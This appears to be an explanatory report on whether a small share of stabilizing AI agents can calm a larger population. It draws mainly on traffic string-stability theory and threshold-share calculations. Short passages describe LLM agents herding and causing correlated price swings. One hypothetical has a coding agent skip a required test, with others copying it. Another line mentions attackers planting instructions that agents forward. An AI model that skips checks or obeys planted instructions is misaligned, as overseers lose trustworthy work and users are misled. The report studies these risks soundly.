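# Can a minority of well-behaved agents stabilize a population of other AI agents?

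## The question, and how harm can arise from agents that each behave reasonably

A phantom traffic jam is a jam that isn't caused by an accident, roadworks or a bottleneck. It forms in dense traffic simply because drivers try to keep a comfortable distance from the car ahead. One driver slows a little, the next slows a little more, and so on until someone well behind comes to a stop. This region of braking, called a stop-and-go wave, travels backwards through the traffic while the cars move forwards.

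In 2008 a Japanese research group that included the physicist Yuki Sugiyama of Nagoya University produced such a wave on a test track. According to the Institute of Physics release *An accident?* (2008), the group put 22 cars on a circular track 230 meters around and asked the drivers to go steadily at 30 km/h. Traffic flowed freely at first. Then the effect of one driver's change of speed spread around the ring, and cars began to stop briefly. The ring had no on-ramp, narrowing or second lane, so the stops could only have come from how the drivers reacted to one another.

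Whether this happens depends largely on traffic density. In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) repeated the group's test on a 314-meter ring, with students driving between 10 and 40 identical small cars. Traffic stayed smooth with 25 cars or fewer and jammed with 28 or more, which puts the critical density between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per meter. The 2008 ring, at about 0.096, was just above it. In one session, a cluster of nearly stopped cars moved backwards at about 20 km/h, much like jams on real expressways. Driving style seems to matter too. On the first test day, speed fluctuations did not grow with density, even with 40 cars on the track, which Tadaki and colleagues attributed to extremely cautious drivers.

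If drivers' reactions cause the stop-and-go wave, changing a few of those reactions might remove it. On a ring road, controlling one car can be enough. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017), a controller set the speed of one car among 21 or 22, and the wave died down.

The question is whether a small share of AI agents, each following a simple rule, can similarly calm a much larger population that other people built and run, and if so, how small that share can be. For driving, the comparison is fairly direct. In *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026), language models drove 22 simulated cars on a copy of the 2008 ring, and stop-and-go waves formed as well, at a similar speed. But most AI agents will never drive a car, and it is much less obvious whether the lesson carries over to other tasks.

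### Agents, populations and shares

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, that carries out a task in steps, using tools and messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, describes these steps as a loop. The agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. The language model does the planning, while ordinary software turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in. Words like "plan" and "choose" describe the output of this process and don't imply that there is a mind inside it.

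Two agents are part of one system if either can affect what the other does or knows. The channel between them might be a message in plain English, a structured request from one program to another, or a folder that both read from and write to, which lets them influence each other without exchanging messages. In this report, a population is a large set of such agents that belong to many owners and share markets, code and message channels.

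Large mixed populations of AI agents are partly a forecast, though some elements already exist. Reid and colleagues point to retailers whose pricing systems react to competitors' live prices many times a day, coding agents working in parallel on the same open-source project, and a Mastercard service, launched in Australia in January 2026, that lets cardholders authorize an agent to complete a purchase. But when they talked to companies in mid-2026, they found that firms rarely connect their agents to one another by design, and that most customer-facing agents have narrow jobs and strict limits.

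A company that runs every agent in a system can change them all, but when the agents belong to many organizations, each can change only its own. On the open internet, there may be nobody with the authority to set rules for the rest. A developer or regulator who wants the whole population to behave better may then have to influence it through the fraction of agents they can change.

"Well-behaved" needs a narrower meaning than usual. The drivers on the 2008 ring were well-behaved in the everyday sense, because they tried to follow a sensible instruction, but they still made a jam. A *stabilizing agent* is a member of the well-behaved minority that follows a rule meant to damp harmful collective dynamics. Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that AI agents that are each aligned, meaning that they act in accordance with human values, need not form an aligned collective.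 Damping depends on what an agent does to the disturbances that reach it, which good values alone don't determine.

The rule also has to be *local*, meaning that it uses only what the agent can observe nearby, with no central command. A car can observe its own speed, the gap in front and the speed of the car ahead. A buying agent might see a few current prices and its own past purchases. The *share*, written γ, is the fraction of the population made up of stabilizing agents, so one stabilizing car in 22 gives γ ≈ 0.045. The *threshold share* is the smallest γ at which the harmful dynamic dies out. A given case may have no threshold, or one far from 5 percent.

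### Feedback loops and correlated decisions

Economists and game theorists usually ask where a group of agents will settle and whether that outcome is good. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that this static picture can miss much of the danger when agents keep adjusting to each other. They instead treat the group as a dynamical system, which is a set of equations, with parameters, that govern how variables change over time. If the agents follow fixed strategies, the variables are their actions and the state of their surroundings. If the agents learn, their strategies are also variables, and the equations include the learning rule.

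Such a system may settle down, but it may also cycle forever or become chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start lead to completely different histories. It may also flip abruptly into another pattern after a small change in a parameter, as traffic did on the stadium ring somewhere between 25 and 28 cars. Hammond and colleagues group cycles, chaos and abrupt shifts under "destabilising dynamics". The share of stabilizing agents, γ, is a parameter like car density, which is one reason to look for a threshold and not just for steady improvement as γ rises.

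The feedback loop is the most familiar of these dynamics. A system's output becomes part of its input, and each trip around the loop makes a disturbance either larger or smaller. Stop-and-go waves are one example. Another is the flash crash of 2010, when automated traders contributed to a collapse in US share prices within minutes. Popularity can also create a feedback loop. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that LLM agents recommending songs converged on those that earlier agents had recommended. Speed makes these problems worse, because fast agents can complete many trips around the loop before a person notices.

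Correlated decisions are a second way the same harm can arise. Many agents make the same decision at the same time because they respond similarly to a common signal. No agent needs to copy another or even know that the others exist. Hammond and colleagues worry that a few leading models may end up making the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents, which would make similar responses normal.

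Reid and colleagues give an example from insurance or retail energy. A few sellers offer much the same service, and many buyer agents shop on behalf of their users. When one seller cuts its price slightly, every buyer agent switches to it, as its user would want. The seller responds to the surge in demand by raising its price. The agents then all switch to whichever seller is now cheapest, that seller raises its price too, and the agents switch again. Each purchase makes sense by itself, but together they cause demand to swing sharply from one seller to the next.

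The example is hypothetical, but a laboratory version exists. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of a small GPT model choose between two identical roads, round after round. If *n* of the *N* commuters take a road, the trip takes

20 + 80 × *n*/*N* minutes,

so an even split costs everyone 60 minutes. Each agent knew the rules and its own road and travel time on the previous five days. In one typical run the agents split 29 to 21. All 29 on the slower road then switched, 19 of the other 21 stayed put, and the split became 2 to 48. After that the crowd swung back and forth between the roads, much as the buyer agents hop between sellers. The average trip in this condition took 96 minutes.

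Information helped or hurt depending on its wording. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip fell to 64 minutes. When Ezaki and colleagues added a sentence warning that many others might switch to that road, about 96 percent of the agents crowded onto the other one and stayed there, and the average went back up to 95 minutes. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95.2 minutes to 26.4 by switching alone, but hardly any did. Avoiding a road that everyone else may be about to take is reasonable, but it fails when everyone reasons that way. Groups of human players who got the same message stayed close to an even split.

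The effect varies by model. Two other model families shifted in the same direction without locking onto one road, and the GPT model did not fully lock with its reasoning mode on. Better models may not fix the problem, though. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that in simulated financial markets, the correlation between agents' unhelpful actions grew with model capability.

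There is disagreement about who can control such dynamics. Reid and colleagues think the effective controls mostly belong to whoever runs the shared environment, because no single agent can see the whole system. For the price-cut problem, they suggest compulsory delays before a transaction takes effect and market-wide monitoring with automatic pauses. One owner could not build either of these into one agent. However, the single car on the ring steadied the traffic without a view of the whole system or any authority over the other drivers. The main question is whether this is peculiar to traffic or possible more generally.

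The result from the ring may not apply to the buyer agents. On the ring, a disturbance reaches the cars one after another, so a single car can intercept it. A price cut reaches all the buyer agents at once, so an agent that doesn't react removes only its own purchase from the surge.

### Five things that can pass between agents

What stabilizing agents have to do, and how many are needed, probably depends on what the agents in the population pass to one another. They may pass on a fluctuation, an error, an example to copy, a convention or a payoff incentive, and it helps to treat these separately even though real cases often mix them.

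A fluctuation is a change in some quantity, such as a speed, a price or the size of an order, that each agent enlarges or shrinks before passing it on. The share of stabilizing agents needed should depend on how much the ordinary agents enlarge the change compared with how much one stabilizing agent can shrink it.

Errors are different because their content matters as well as their size. Hammond and colleagues had the model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and answer factual questions from each version. Its accuracy fell from about 96 percent at the start to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. Some errors are deliberate, as when an attacker plants instructions in a text that each receiving agent forwards to others. A careful agent can stop only what comes through it, so its position in the network may matter more than the overall share of careful agents.

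Agents can copy each other's behavior without exchanging messages. Suppose a coding agent skips a tedious test and its work is accepted anyway. A second agent on the same project, with the whole episode in its context, may then skip the test too. The share of well-behaved agents needed to stabilize such a population may depend on how many rule-breakers each agent sees and on whether good conduct spreads as easily as bad.

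Conventions pass between agents as expectations. Agents use a certain message format, or take a certain word to mean that a job is finished, because the agents they deal with do the same. Reid and colleagues warn that such informal patterns become hard to change once enough agents follow them, and may outlast the agents that introduced them. A minority trying to replace a bad convention may therefore achieve little until it reaches a tipping point, after which the new convention could hold without further help.

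Payoff incentives are perhaps the most difficult case. Bariach and Law imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while the other ten carry on and come home with a full catch. Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time. The well-behaved share starts at 90 percent, far above anything in the traffic experiments, but it may not last. Boats that turn back give up their catch, so the well-behaved group can shrink with every trip.

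## String stability: how a disturbance grows from one car to the next

A fluctuation is the easiest to analyze of the five things that agents can pass to one another, and the analysis is furthest along for lines of cars. Suppose a car slows slightly. The driver behind reacts late, so the gap shrinks too far, and this driver has to go slower than the car in front to restore it. When the front car speeds up again, the driver behind is late again, finds a large gap ahead and briefly goes faster than the front car. *Power laws and phase transitions in heterogenous car following with reaction times* (2021) traces this effect through a simulated line of seven cars. The swings in speed get larger towards the back, and the seventh car has to stop.

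With other driving habits, the swings shrink towards the back of the line instead of growing. A single inequality separates the two cases.

### A driver as three numbers

Most models of car-following assume that a driver sets the car's acceleration based on the gap ahead, the difference in speed from the car in front, and the car's own speed. This rule may be complicated, but when traffic is nearly steady, with every car at almost the same speed and gap, it can be approximated by a linear rule that uses its slopes at the steady state. Zheng, Wang and Li (2018) carry out this step, called linearization, for a general car-following rule in *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles*.

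Let *y* be how far a car is ahead of where it would be in steady flow, and *y*₊ the same distance for the car in front. One dot marks a rate of change, so *ẏ* is the car's deviation in speed, and two dots mark its acceleration. The linearized driver is then

*ÿ* = α₁(*y*₊ − *y*) − α₂*ẏ* + α₃*ẏ*₊

The coefficient α₁ is the extra acceleration for each extra meter of gap, and α₃ is the response to the speed of the car in front. The coefficient α₂ is the response to the car's own speed, and it combines two effects, since going faster both closes the gap and leaves the driver with less reason to accelerate. Any sensible driver has α₁ > 0 and α₂ > α₃ > 0, which means speeding up when the gap widens, when the car in front pulls away, or when one's own speed drops.

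### The amplification factor

Now let the car in front speed up and slow down in a regular wobble. Any small disturbance is a sum of wobbles of different frequencies, and in a linear model they don't interfere, so each frequency can be treated separately. The Laplace transform, a standard tool for such equations, replaces every rate of change by multiplication by a variable *s*. Writing *Y* and *Y*₊ for the transformed deviations gives

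(*s*² + α₂*s* + α₁) *Y* = (α₃*s* + α₁) *Y*₊

and dividing gives the ratio of the follower's wobble to the leader's:

*F*(*s*) = (α₃*s* + α₁) / (*s*² + α₂*s* + α₁)

Engineers call *F* the transfer function. For a wobble of ω radians per second, set *s* = *i*ω, where *i* is the square root of −1. The magnitude |*F*(*i*ω)| is the *amplification factor* at that frequency, meaning the size of the wobble when it leaves the car divided by its size when it arrived. Its square is

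|*F*(*i*ω)|² = (α₁² + α₃²ω²) / (α₁² + (α₂² − 2α₁)ω² + ω⁴)

At ω = 0 this equals 1 whatever the coefficients, because a follower eventually matches any permanent change in the leader's speed. At other frequencies, comparing the top with the bottom shows that the wobble doesn't grow as long as α₂² − α₃² − 2α₁ + ω² ≥ 0. The ω² term helps, but for very slow wobbles it is close to zero. So for no wobble to grow at any frequency, the drivers need

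Δ = α₂² − α₃² − 2α₁ ≥ 0

This is the condition for *string stability*, the property that a small disturbance does not grow as it passes along the chain. Bahavarnia and Taha (2024) explain in *How many autonomous vehicles are required to stabilize traffic flow?* that when the condition fails, every disturbance with a frequency between 0 and √(−Δ) grows, while faster ones still shrink. A driver who sees a string-unstable line absorb a quick tap on the brakes may therefore wrongly conclude that it is stable.

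### Which driving habits break the condition

The condition is easier to read when rewritten as

(α₂ − α₃)(α₂ + α₃) ≥ 2α₁

The right side is the response to the gap, and the left side grows with the responses to speed. Drivers who respond strongly to the gap but weakly to speed will amplify disturbances.

An extreme case is a driver who tries to hold a fixed distance at any speed. The car's own speed then matters only through its effect on the gap, so α₂ = α₃, the left side is zero, and the condition always fails. Engineers designing automated platoons, which are lines of closely spaced cars under computer control, encountered this problem early. Darbha (1997), in *String stability of interconnected systems*, credits Peppard and, separately, Caudill and Garrard with showing that such a rule amplifies errors if each car has information only about the one ahead. Shladover later restored stability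 by also giving every car information about the platoon's leader, so the rule was no longer purely local.

Human drivers usually leave more room at higher speeds. The optimal velocity model, which a group of Japanese physicists including Sugiyama published in 1995, builds this in. Each gap has a preferred speed, *V*, and the driver accelerates in proportion to the shortfall from it. Zheng and colleagues use a version with an added response to the speed difference:

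acceleration = *a* × (*V*(gap) − own speed) + *b* × (speed of car in front − own speed)

Here α₁ = *aV*′, α₂ = *a* + *b* and α₃ = *b*, where *V*′ is how much the preferred speed rises per extra meter of gap. Substituting these, the condition becomes

*a* + 2*b* ≥ 2*V*′

So drivers need to react quickly to speed if their preferred speed depends steeply on the gap. If a driver keeps a constant time gap, such as two seconds, *V*′ is 1 divided by that gap, so following more closely demands quicker reactions. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with nine simulated cars behind a leader that brakes and then speeds up again. At a time gap of 0.75 seconds, the overshoot grows towards the back of the line. At 3.2 seconds, each car responds more smoothly than the one ahead. For the responses used in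 the simulation, the condition puts the boundary between growing and shrinking disturbances at about 1.24 seconds. However, longer gaps let fewer cars through per hour.

### A worked example

Bahavarnia and Taha take α₁ = 0.3π, α₂ = 1.5 and α₃ = 0.9 for their human drivers. In the optimal velocity model these values correspond to *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.9 and *V*′ = π/2, all per second. On the preferred-speed curve that Zheng and colleagues use, the slope is π/2 at a gap of 20 meters and a speed of 15 meters per second, or 54 km/h. Nothing about this driver looks reckless. But

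Δ = 1.5² − 0.9² − 2 × 0.3π = 2.25 − 0.81 − 1.885 = −0.445

so traffic made up of such drivers is string unstable. The frequencies that grow run from 0 to √0.445 ≈ 0.667 radians per second, which covers every wobble that takes longer than about 9.4 seconds. Growth is fastest near 0.45 radians per second, or one wobble every 14 seconds, where the amplification factor is about 1.024.

A driver would hardly notice an increase of 2.4 percent, but the factors multiply from car to car. After *n* identical cars, the wobble is 1.024 to the power *n* times as large. That is about 1.6 times after 20 cars and 11 times after 100, so a speed variation of 1 km/h either way becomes one of about 11 km/h. Because the factors multiply, one stabilizing car with a factor well below 1 can cancel the growth that many others cause.

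Fairly modest changes would make this traffic string stable. The condition would hold if the drivers responded about 40 percent more strongly to speed differences, with *b* at 1.27 or above. Changing the density would also work, because on the same preferred-speed curve, *V*′ is too steep only for gaps between roughly 13 and 27 meters. At larger gaps the same drivers are string stable, which is one possible explanation for the density threshold that Tadaki and colleagues found on their ring. Very dense traffic is also stable in the model, but it moves too slowly to be much of an improvement.

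### A steady driver in an unsteady line

The driver in this example would pass an ordinary driving test. Behind a leader that holds a constant speed, any error in the follower's position dies away because the roots of *s*² + 1.5*s* + 0.3π = 0 have negative real parts (−0.75). Errors shrink roughly in proportion to *e*^(−0.75*t*), to about a tenth of their size after three seconds. Molnár, Hopka and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual Rings on Highways*, call this property plant stability and treat it as a requirement for string stability, but it isn't sufficient. For the linearized driver, plant stability requires only that α₁ and α₂ be positive. String stability also depends on how the car responds when the leader's speed varies, which a test of one car on its own could easily miss.

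*Traffic Dynamics* (1959), by Robert Herman and his co-authors, derived separate criteria for local stability and for stability along a chain of cars. Engineers working on automated highways took up the idea in the following decades. Later papers cite the general definition from Swaroop and Hedrick's *String Stability of Interconnected Systems* (1996). Swaroop is the same person as Darbha, whose dissertation on the subject Hedrick supervised.

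Swaroop and Hedrick's definition covers an endless chain of interacting systems, which need not be cars. Roughly, the chain is string stable if, for any limit on how far the systems may stray from steady operation, there is one bound on starting errors, the same for every system, that keeps them all within that limit forever. They showed that a chain is string stable if each system's influence on its neighbors is weak enough.

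The chain has to be endless because any finite platoon of individually stable cars meets the definition, as Darbha points out. With a fixed number of cars, some starting error is always small enough to keep later errors within the required limit, but it may be impractically small. In the worked example, a wobble at the worst frequency would grow by a factor of about 24 billion over 1,000 cars. To keep the last car within a meter of its proper place, the first would have to hold its position to within less than the width of an atom. The practical test is whether the tolerable error stays the same as the line gets longer.

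### What reaction delay does

In the formulas so far, drivers react without delay. Disturbances still grow, because a car needs time to reach its preferred speed and the gap keeps changing in the meantime. This seems to conflict with *Power laws and phase transitions in heterogenous car following with reaction times*, which treats delayed reactions as essentially the origin of stop-and-go waves.

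Bando, Hasebe and colleagues (1998), in *Analysis of Optimal Velocity Model with Explicit Delay*, tested how much drivers' reaction time matters. They used the original optimal velocity model, which has no response to speed differences, and fitted its parameters to data from Japanese motorways. Even with no reaction time, a car in this model copies the movements of the one ahead about a second late, as real cars do. Adding a reaction time of up to 0.2 seconds changed little, and had much the same effect as making drivers less sensitive. With longer delays, short waves, which the original model always damps, could also grow, and beyond 0.44 seconds a single car could no longer settle behind a leader driving at constant speed.

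How much this matters depends on how slowly people react. Bando and colleagues put the physical response time at around a tenth of a second. *Delayed Car-Following Dynamics for Human and Robotic Drivers* (Orosz, Moehlis and Bullo, 2011) gives 0.5 to 1.5 seconds for people and 0.1 to 0.2 for computer-controlled cars. If those figures are right, the motorway parameters can't fully describe human drivers, since most people can follow a steady car without trouble. Real drivers probably react later but also more gently. Molnár and colleagues, for example, use a delay of 0.8 seconds and a much weaker response to the gap than Bando and colleagues do.

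In the transfer function, a delay of τ seconds in the driver's whole response turns the *s*² in the denominator into *s*²*e*^(*s*τ). With τ = 0.3 seconds in the worked example, the largest amplification factor rises from 1.024 to about 1.085, so a wobble grows about fivefold over 20 cars instead of 1.6 times. The period of the most amplified wobble also falls from 14 seconds to 7. This agrees with a general proof by Orosz and colleagues that delay introduces high-frequency oscillations, which appear on the road as short waves. Delay doesn't seem to be necessary for phantom jams, but it makes them considerably more likely. Computer-controlled cars therefore have an advantage if their designers keep the delay short.

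### Why a ring can stand in for a long road

On a ring, the first car follows the last, so a wobble that passes through all *n* cars must match itself when it returns. This requires *F*(*s*)ⁿ = 1. Each solution is a wave that fits around the ring a whole number of times, and traffic is unstable if any of these waves grows over time. As *n* increases at a fixed density, the ring has room for more and longer waves, until they cover essentially every frequency a wobble on a straight road could have. Orosz and colleagues showed that the stability conditions for a ring and for a long line of cars then become the same, with or without reaction delay.

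A ring is also more convenient. It has no ends, so nobody has to specify what enters or leaves. The experimenter sets the density exactly by choosing the number of cars, and there are real experiments to compare the models with.

But an experiment on a small ring can be misleading. Hayat, Piccoli and Xiang (2022) point out in *Stability of multi-population traffic flows* that a ring with few cars may be stable even though a larger one with the same drivers and density is not. The waves that grow are too long to fit on a small ring. For the worked example, the formula that Orosz and colleagues derive for a ring of any size gives a cutoff between 11 and 12 cars. After a small disturbance, eleven of these drivers would return to steady flow, but with twelve on a proportionally longer track, a wave would grow.

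A growing wave on a ring keeps returning to the same cars, but on an open road it may grow as it travels while moving away from any given spot, leaving steady traffic there. *Car-following models* (Wilson and Ward, 2010) divides string instability into an absolute kind, which persists at a fixed place, and convective kinds, which drift away upstream or downstream. The sign of Δ matters for convective instability too, because drivers further along the road still meet the wave, even though a roadside camera might record only a brief slowdown.

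### Why the theory covers only small disturbances

Linearization replaces a driver's rule with its slopes near steady flow, so it is accurate only while traffic stays near steady flow. A wobble can't keep growing by 2.4 percent per car forever, because a car's speed can't fall below zero and drivers don't exceed some top speed. In the simulations by Bando and colleagues, the growth ends in a fixed pattern of dense clusters separated by open stretches, and each car alternates between the same two combinations of speed and gap. Linear theory can predict that steady traffic will break down, but not how bad the resulting jam will be.

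When Hayat and colleagues prove that traffic is stable, they show only that it returns to steady flow if it starts close enough to that flow. A driver who brakes hard for a dog may push the traffic well outside that range. The models also leave out lane changes, and most of the formulas here assume identical drivers. Bahavarnia and Taha warn of a "huge gap" between their theoretical results and real traffic.

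This matters because a stabilizing car might have either of two jobs. It might have to stop small disturbances from growing into a wave, and Δ and the amplification factor are well suited to judging that. Or it might have to remove a wave that has already formed, as the controlled car did in the experiment by Stern and colleagues. A car that does the first job well by these measures could still struggle with the second. Only simulations of the full driving rule, or tests with real cars, can show whether it would.

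## How large a share of stabilizing cars is enough

In the worked example, each human driver enlarges a slow wobble by up to 2.4 percent. A stabilizing car must shrink the wobble enough to offset the growth caused by the human drivers around it. For small disturbances, the number of drivers whose effect one stabilizing car can offset determines the minimum share of stabilizing cars needed.

### The mixed-traffic condition

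Suppose *n* cars share a single lane. Of these, *m* are automated cars with the same controller, and identical human drivers control the rest. The human transfer function is *F*, as before. The automated car has one of the same form, with its own three coefficients:

*G*(*s*) = (β₃*s* + β₁) / (*s*² + β₂*s* + β₁)

Each β plays the same role as the α with the same number. As a wobble passes along the line, each human driver multiplies its size by |*F*| and each automated car multiplies it by |*G*|. It comes out no larger than it went in if

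|*F*|ⁿ⁻ᵐ × |*G*|ᵐ ≤ 1

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Dividing by *n*, and writing γ for the share *m*/*n*, gives

(1 − γ) ln|*F*| + γ ln|*G*| ≤ 0

This has to hold at every frequency. *Stabilizing Traffic Flow via a Single Autonomous Vehicle* (Cui, Seibold and colleagues, 2017) derives the condition for a ring with one automated car. It assumes that this car keeps the same gap as a human driver in steady traffic, because a longer gap would tempt other drivers to cut in.

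The condition leads directly to a threshold. Suppose the automated car is itself string stable, so ln|*G*| is negative at every frequency above zero. Frequencies that human drivers already damp then cause no trouble. At the frequencies that human drivers amplify, the condition becomes

(1 − γ)/γ ≤ −ln|*G*| / ln|*F*|

The left side is the number of human drivers per automated car. The right side is the number of drivers whose amplification one automated car can cancel at that frequency. Let *J* be the smallest value of the right side over all the frequencies that grow. Then

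γ ≥ 1/(*J* + 1)

The frequency that determines *J* may not be the one human drivers amplify most, because the automated car may damp wobbles at some frequencies much better than at others.

When the human drivers differ, the average of their ln|*F*| values replaces the single value. A calm human driver with |*F*| below 1 therefore contributes to stability, just as an automated car does.

### Two groups of drivers

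An automated car with β = (0.3, 1.5, 0.5) responds to its own speed as strongly as the human driver in the worked example, but only about a third as strongly to the gap and a little over half as strongly to the speed of the car in front. Its Δ is 1.5² − 0.5² − 2 × 0.3 = 1.4, so it is string stable by a wide margin.

With the human drivers of the worked example, α = (0.3π, 1.5, 0.9), the hardest frequency is about 0.35 radians per second, or one wobble every 18 seconds. At that frequency |*F*| is 1.0204 and |*G*| is 0.630, so

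*J* = 0.462 / 0.0202 ≈ 22.9

and the threshold share is 1/23.9, or about 4.2 percent. As a check, 22 human drivers followed by one automated car multiply this wobble by 0.98. With 23 human drivers the factor is just above 1.

That share is very close to the one in the ring experiment by Stern and colleagues, but the match is mostly coincidence, because their car used a different controller and faced a fully formed wave.

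If the human drivers respond 13 percent less to their own speed, with α₂ at 1.3 instead of 1.5, and nothing else changes, the peak amplification factor rises from 1.024 to about 1.12. A wobble can then grow ninefold over 20 cars instead of 1.6-fold. The range of growing frequencies also widens, from 0.67 to 1.00 radians per second. The same automated car now cancels the amplification of only about 6.8 drivers, and the threshold triples to about 12.8 percent.

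Reaction delay has a similar effect. If the original drivers react 0.3 seconds late and the automated car has no delay, *J* falls to about 11.5 and the threshold rises to about 8 percent. The figure of one car in twenty therefore holds only for a particular pairing of drivers and controller, and fairly ordinary differences between drivers can change it by a factor of two or three.

### One car on a ring of any size

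The formula also suggests a way to need fewer automated cars, which is to design one with a larger *J*. If nothing limits the controller, *J* has no upper limit either. Cui and colleagues showed that a single automated car can stabilize a ring with any number of human drivers. Their simplest controller copies the human driving rule and adds a pull towards the steady speed of the traffic:

acceleration = human rule + *c* × (steady speed − own speed)

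This car needs a good estimate of the steady speed, but it doesn't need to see anything beyond the car in front.

Zheng and colleagues studied a more general case, in which the automated car can choose any acceleration, using the gap and speed of every car on the ring. They found that the traffic is "not completely controllable, but is stabilizable". *Controllability Analysis and Optimal Control of Mixed Traffic Flow* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions of these terms. A system is controllable if some choice of inputs can take it from any state to any other state in any given time. It is stabilizable if the parts that the inputs can't influence are stable on their own.

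On a ring, the automated car can't make every gap longer at once, because the gaps must add up to the length of the track. This does no harm, since a total that stays constant can't grow into a wave. Zheng and colleagues proved that, for any number of cars, every other pattern of disturbance either responds to the automated car or dies out without help. Wang and colleagues extended the proof to human drivers who differ from one another, under a mild condition on their driving.

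Because the total space between cars is fixed, an automated car that keeps a shorter gap than the others leaves them more room, and their drivers go faster. In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, traffic sped up by over 6 percent when 5 percent of the cars were automated.

These theorems show that a suitable rule exists, but not that a real car could follow it. Zheng and colleagues' controller uses information from the whole ring, so it isn't local. Cui and colleagues' controller is close to local, but its strength *c* must grow exponentially with the number of cars. For 100 drivers like those in the worked example, *c* has to be about 24 per second. The car would then respond to a speed error of 1 km/h by accelerating or braking at nearly 7 meters per second squared, roughly the rate of braking in an emergency stop.

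### Growth between one stabilizing car and the next

Cui and colleagues found their own result hard to believe, because it implies that one car could stabilize thousands of unstable drivers on a very large ring. They note that the controller's strength doesn't fully explain this, because even a strong response to a tiny deviation is a small acceleration.

Their explanation is that stability concerns only what happens eventually. A wobble that starts just behind the automated car grows as it passes every human driver on the ring, and only then can the automated car reduce it. Cui and colleagues simulated a ring of 44 cars with four settings of *c*. The weakest setting failed to stabilize the traffic, while the strongest removed almost the entire wobble as soon as it reached the automated car. But the wobble's peak before it reached the automated car was the same in all four runs.

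Drivers are never perfectly steady, so new disturbances constantly arise in real traffic. Traffic that is stable in theory may therefore never get close to steady flow. With 22 of the original drivers between automated cars, a new disturbance grows by a factor of at most about 1.7 before an automated car damps it, but with 184 drivers the factor is about 80. No controller that reacts only to the car in front can reduce these factors, since they depend only on the human drivers and the distance to the next automated car.

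Placement matters for the same reason, although the threshold formula leaves it out. A product doesn't depend on the order of its factors, so moving the automated cars around a ring doesn't change whether disturbances die out in the end. Bahavarnia and Taha (2026) point this out in *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles*, but they still space their automated cars evenly because earlier research suggested that even spacing may handle disturbances better.

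The spacing of the automated cars can make a large difference to how much a wobble grows, even when the ring is stable by the formula. Suppose a ring has 88 of the original drivers and four automated cars. If the automated cars are evenly spaced, a wobble passes 22 human drivers between one automated car and the next, and grows by a factor of at most 1.7. If all four automated cars drive in a row, the wobble passes 88 human drivers before reaching them and can grow eightfold.

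Nobody spaces out the automated cars on an open road. If they make up 5 percent of traffic and mix with the other cars at random, about one in 22 of the stretches between them will contain 60 or more human drivers. A wobble that starts at the front of such a stretch can grow fourfold before it reaches the next automated car. Some parts of the road may therefore be poorly protected even when the average share of automated cars is above the threshold.

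### What a realistic controller can cancel

Real cars have limited acceleration, and their controllers can't respond arbitrarily strongly or weakly. Bahavarnia and Taha (2024) therefore put lower and upper bounds on the three coefficients and looked for the controller that needs the smallest share of automated cars. With the drivers of the worked example, one automated car could stabilize at most 184 human drivers, a share of about 0.54 percent. Without the bounds, there was no limit on that number.

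The formula gives the same number for a car with β = (0.01, 2, 0.01), which shows what such a small share would require. The comparison below uses the same human drivers throughout. The controller in the top row is the best one Bahavarnia and Taha's method finds when all three coefficients must lie between 0.8 and 2.

| Automated car (β₁, β₂, β₃) | Most human drivers per automated car | Threshold share | Time for an error to shrink to a tenth | Change in gap when the car ahead changes speed by 1 m/s for good |
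|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 2, 0.8) | 5 | 15.4% | 4 seconds | 1.5 meters |
| (0.3, 1.5, 0.5) | 22 | 4.2% | 10 seconds | 3.3 meters |
| (0.01, 2, 0.01) | 184 | 0.54% | nearly 8 minutes | 199 meters |

The car in the bottom row damps wobbles so well because it barely reacts to the car in front. When that car moves back and forth by a meter, the automated car moves by about a centimeter. But it also barely reacts to lasting changes. If it starts with a gap of 20 meters and the car in front permanently slows by 0.1 meters per second, this rule would let the gap close almost completely. A real car would have to detect the change in steady speed and adjust its target, or brake for safety, and either would depart from the rule in the formula. Bahavarnia and Taha also observed that looser bounds on the controller allow a smaller share of automated cars but make the traffic slower to settle.

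A safety requirement narrows the choice further. In *Stabilizing traffic with autonomous vehicles* (2018), Wu, Bayen and Mehta start from the same ratio of logarithms, but add a limit on how far the automated car's gap may stray from normal. After passing *n* human drivers, a wobble is |*F*|ⁿ times its original size. The automated car follows only the fraction *G* of it, and its gap has to absorb the rest, so the gap changes by

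|*F*|ⁿ × |1 − *G*|

times the original disturbance. A perfectly steady car has *G* = 0 and takes the full wobble in its gap. Behind 184 drivers from the worked example, an initial error of 25 centimeters would use up a gap of 20 meters.

Wu and colleagues based their limits on the controller on comfortable acceleration, about half that of gravity, and on how much lane changes typically alter the gap between cars. Their human drivers follow the intelligent driver model, a widely used car-following rule, and react much more gently than those in the worked example. On these assumptions, one automated car can safely stabilize up to 16 human drivers, so the threshold share is about 6 percent. This result held at every traffic density and for small variations in human driving.

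Even that controller looks hard to use on a road. After optimization, it ignores the gap and reacts only to the speed of the car in front and the steady speed of the traffic. With the coefficients that Wu and colleagues report, if the car in front permanently slowed by 1 meter per second, the automated car would slow by only about a third as much and keep getting closer. Like the 184-driver car, it also needs a correct, up-to-date estimate of the steady speed. For these models, a share of roughly 5 to 15 percent seems more believable than half a percent, though it could be higher if drivers react late.

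### The endless road, and feedback from behind

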